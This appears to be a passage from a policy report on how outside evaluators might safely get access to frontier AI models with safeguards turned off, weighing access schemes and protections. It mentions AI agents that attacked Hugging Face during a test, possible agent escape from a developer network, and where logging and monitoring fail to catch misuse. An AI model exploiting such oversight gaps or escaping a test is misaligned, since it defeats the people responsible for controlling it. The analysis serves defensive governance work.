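None of these experts argues that only governments should test models without safeguards. American policy comes closest to that position. Under the voluntary framework, federal evaluators test models with classified benchmarks before a wider release, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

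There is a good case for going further and giving access only to government laboratories. They can employ people with security clearances, keep the work on isolated machines and prosecute staff who leak. Some of their staff know things about weapons that no private tester may lawfully know, so only they can tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is right. Restricting access to a few laboratories would also leave far fewer accounts for an attacker to steal.

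Outsiders can't check the results of secret evaluations. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that such evaluations give no real assurance to people who worry about AI safety. It says they also let people suspect that a company won approval through political favour, or that a model failed for political reasons. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, which ran the taskforce, adds that giving a government access first shuts out other countries. It also warns that a company negotiating alone with a government is in a poor position to refuse the government's requests.

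Published rules would partly settle who gets access and under what protections. RUSI points to the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers to evaluate models and can appoint independent experts. But RUSI also says that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Scale AI suggests that governments choose which dangers to test for and that outside firms build and run the tests. Scale AI sells evaluations, so it would profit from this arrangement.

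The case for government-only access is convincing for nuclear weapons and other risks that require secret knowledge to assess. It is much weaker when the leading specialists work at universities or private firms, because a government that excludes them may keep the model secure but misjudge its risks.

### Tests that the developer runs for the tester

A developer could also keep the helpful-only model to itself and run other people's tests on it. Bucknall and Trager describe one such scheme from OpenMined, which builds software for analysing private data. In this scheme, testers write code against a mock version of the system, then have it run remotely on the real one and get the results without using the model directly.

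With this arrangement, a tester has no account to misuse or lose, and the most dangerous answers can stay on the developer's servers. The tester gives up little on a multiple-choice test, because they need only the score and some assurance that it is genuine.

That assurance is hard to get. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, a think tank that studies AI policy, said of the developers, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). A developer could test a weaker version, make little effort to get the model's best performance, or train the next model on the test questions. Even an honest developer can't easily reproduce how a biologist would follow up on a strange answer. A study of how much a model helps people also requires those people to use it.

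Technical checks can solve some of these problems. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) suggest using digital signatures or hashes to confirm that the developer tested the right model. These are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. They can't show whether the developer tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. To check that, the outside tester would need to watch the test or specify every step in advance.

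Developer-run tests are therefore most useful as a first stage. If they give a clear answer, no outside tester needs the helpful-only model. Otherwise, the tester has a specific reason to ask for it. Having the developer run the test doesn't stop a model from causing harm by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were in a test that OpenAI ran.

### Hosted access graded by danger and trust

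Bucknall and Trager propose "differentiated access", in which researchers would get only the access their project needs. The more sensitive kinds would go to people who had earned greater trust and could show that their security was adequate. A board independent of the company's own research would decide case by case. Bucknall and Trager were mainly concerned with how far researchers could see into a model, but the same rule could cover how many safeguards are turned off. RUSI's commentary calls it reasonable to give vetted experts versions both with and without guardrails.

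Unlike wide access or government-only access, this approach can account for the two things that most affect the risk: how far the model is ahead of freely available ones and how secure the tester is. A developer might let dozens of university groups use a helpful-only version of last year's model, which adds little to what anyone can download, but limit the newest one to two or three teams with locked-down machines.

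Under tiered access, however, a company could put its critics in the lowest tier and call it a security decision. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and how a rejected tester can appeal. It also reports that some security researchers in existing tiered programmes don't know what kind of access they have. Bucknall and Trager concede that it will be hard to set fair criteria or even to agree on what counts as research.

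Their independent board would help if the company couldn't choose or dismiss its members. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an independent party quickly mediate when a company and an auditor disagree about access. They also propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Auditors could do this today without a new institution, but it would pressure a company only if customers, insurers or regulators read the report.

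Graded access deals with the risk better than the other three approaches, and it can include them. For example, the top tier could be for governments alone, and developer-run tests could serve people who don't qualify for direct use. But graded access is also the easiest approach to abuse, because outsiders can't easily tell an unfair decision from a cautious one.

### What each protection does

Whoever gets access, the same protections are available. Each helps against some of the three routes to harm and does little about the others.

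| Protection | Tester misuses the model | Outsider gets hold of it | Model causes harm in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Makes it less likely | Helps if it covers the tester's security | No effect |
| Named accounts | Deters it | Makes theft harder | No effect |
| Automatic expiry | Shortens it | Shortens it | Little effect |
| Limit to one risk domain | Narrows it | Narrows it | Helps if hacking filters stay on |
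| On-site work | Makes it harder | Makes it much harder | May put the developer's systems at risk |
| Secure enclave | May hide it | Protects the weights | No effect |
| Logging | Deters it and helps detect it | Helps detect it | Helps if someone watches live |

Tlaie and Farrell rate threats to remote testing on two scales from 1 to 5, one for the attacker's resources and one for how deliberate the act has to be. Accidentally posting an access key online scores 1 on both. Phishing for a tester's password scores 2 for resources and 4 for intent, and state espionage scores 5 on both. A careless mistake can expose a hosted helpful-only model, whereas stealing a large model's weights usually takes a capable attacker. Simple account controls therefore deserve attention before more elaborate technology.

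Vetting is the main protection against a tester who means to do harm. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening staff and assessing a testing organisation's security before it gets access. A check may reveal a criminal record or a hidden tie to a competitor, but it can't predict what someone will do later. Vetting also takes time, so it has to happen in advance when testers have only a few days with a model. Strict rules reduce an already small pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues note that many specialists own shares in the companies they would examine, and that export controls may keep foreign nationals from seeing some information.

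Named accounts give each person their own login. Hurel and colleagues recommend protecting them with hardware security keys, small devices the user needs to log in, which make a stolen password much less useful. This is little trouble for a person typing questions. Automated tests are harder to protect, because a program that sends thousands of requests needs a stored access key, and anyone who copies that key can use it. Restricting the key to particular machines would help. Named accounts don't stop people from abusing access they hold for their job, as the contractor's worker in the Mythos Preview case reportedly did.

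Automatic expiry closes an account when the test ends, even if no one remembers to close it. But if a developer later disputes a finding, the tester can't run the test again. Charnock and colleagues say that independent replication needs stable access to the same model, and Bucknall and Trager want older versions to stay available for this reason. A developer can meet both needs by closing the account on time and reopening it for a specific check.

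Testers still have the data they saved after their access expires. Hurel and colleagues therefore suggest contracts that require testers to destroy data. This makes sense for dangerous answers, but it also destroys the evidence that another scientist would need to check the result or an investigator would need after an incident. The tester could keep the scores and give the most dangerous transcripts to the developer or a government laboratory for storage.

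A developer can limit a variant to one risk domain by removing only the safeguards that would block the test. A biologist would get a model that answers questions about viruses but still refuses to attack a computer network, so a stolen account would be useful to fewer criminals. Keeping the hacking filters on also makes the model less likely to break into outside systems during a biology test. Brundage and colleagues describe a related practice in which different auditors examine different parts of a company's operations, so that none sees everything.

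These limits make it harder to study threats that cross domains, such as an attack on a laboratory's computers to obtain a pathogen. The developer also has to produce and check several variants, and each may behave a little differently from the public model. Filters are easier to divide by subject than trained refusals are, because the developer can turn off one classifier without retraining anything.

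On-site testers travel to the developer's offices and use its machines. Charnock and colleagues mention escorts and supervised reading rooms, which other industries already use. This arrangement prevents anyone from logging in remotely with a stolen password and makes it hard to leave with a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell consider it the most secure format but "currently unfeasible" as a general requirement, because governments may resist inspections by foreigners and no international body has the authority to arrange them. They think voluntary visits are already possible.

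Visits to the developer's office take time and travel, and they suit a week of interviews better than months of experiments. Testers also depend on the developer for equipment and may be unable to bring classified questions into its office. If an AI agent escaped during a test, the escape would start inside the developer's own network.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from whoever operates the machine. The developer could put its model in the enclave and the tester could put in its questions, and neither could copy the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have taken part in trials of OpenMined's software with enclaves on Nvidia chips, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Tlaie and Farrell thought enclaves were the most promising technology of this kind, though in 2025 they didn't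 know whether one could handle a model with billions of parameters. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

Enclaves protect the weights and the tester's questions, but they don't stop a tester from misusing a helpful-only model's answers. If the developer can't see the questions, it can't notice when a tester has stopped testing and begun planning an attack.

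### Logging and the tester's independence

Logging lets a developer notice misuse, a stolen account or an agent that goes beyond its task. It also deters misuse by testers who know that someone may read the logs. Hurel and colleagues want developers and testers to share responsibility for recording and reviewing sessions, and want developers to check requests for suspicious patterns.

Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, think a secure test environment should keep the company from observing the tests at all, so that it can't prepare its next model for them. A government laboratory also has its own reason to keep tests secret, because its questions may reveal what it knows about a weapon or which attacks it fears. This secrecy adds little risk when the model still refuses dangerous requests, but with a helpful-only model it removes the developer's best chance of detecting misuse.

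One compromise is to record details of each session but not its content. Tlaie and Farrell describe tamper-proof logs of who used the system, what they ran and when. If the developer sees only the names, times and number of requests, it could still detect some stolen accounts, but probably not an authorised tester who misuses the model during normal working hours.

The tester's organisation could also keep the full record and give a sealed copy to a third party, such as a government office or an accredited auditor, to open only after an incident. This would protect the test questions and help investigators, but the third party would open the copy too late to prevent harm. It would also create another collection of dangerous answers to guard.

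Automatic monitoring could act sooner. A program could read every exchange and alert a person only when something appeared to fall outside the agreed test, so the developer's staff wouldn't see routine questions. This works better for hacking tests, where the permitted targets are known, than for biology tests, where a tester and a terrorist might ask for the same protocol in the same words. A developer that can't read biology testers' questions has to rely more on vetting, small teams and supervised premises.
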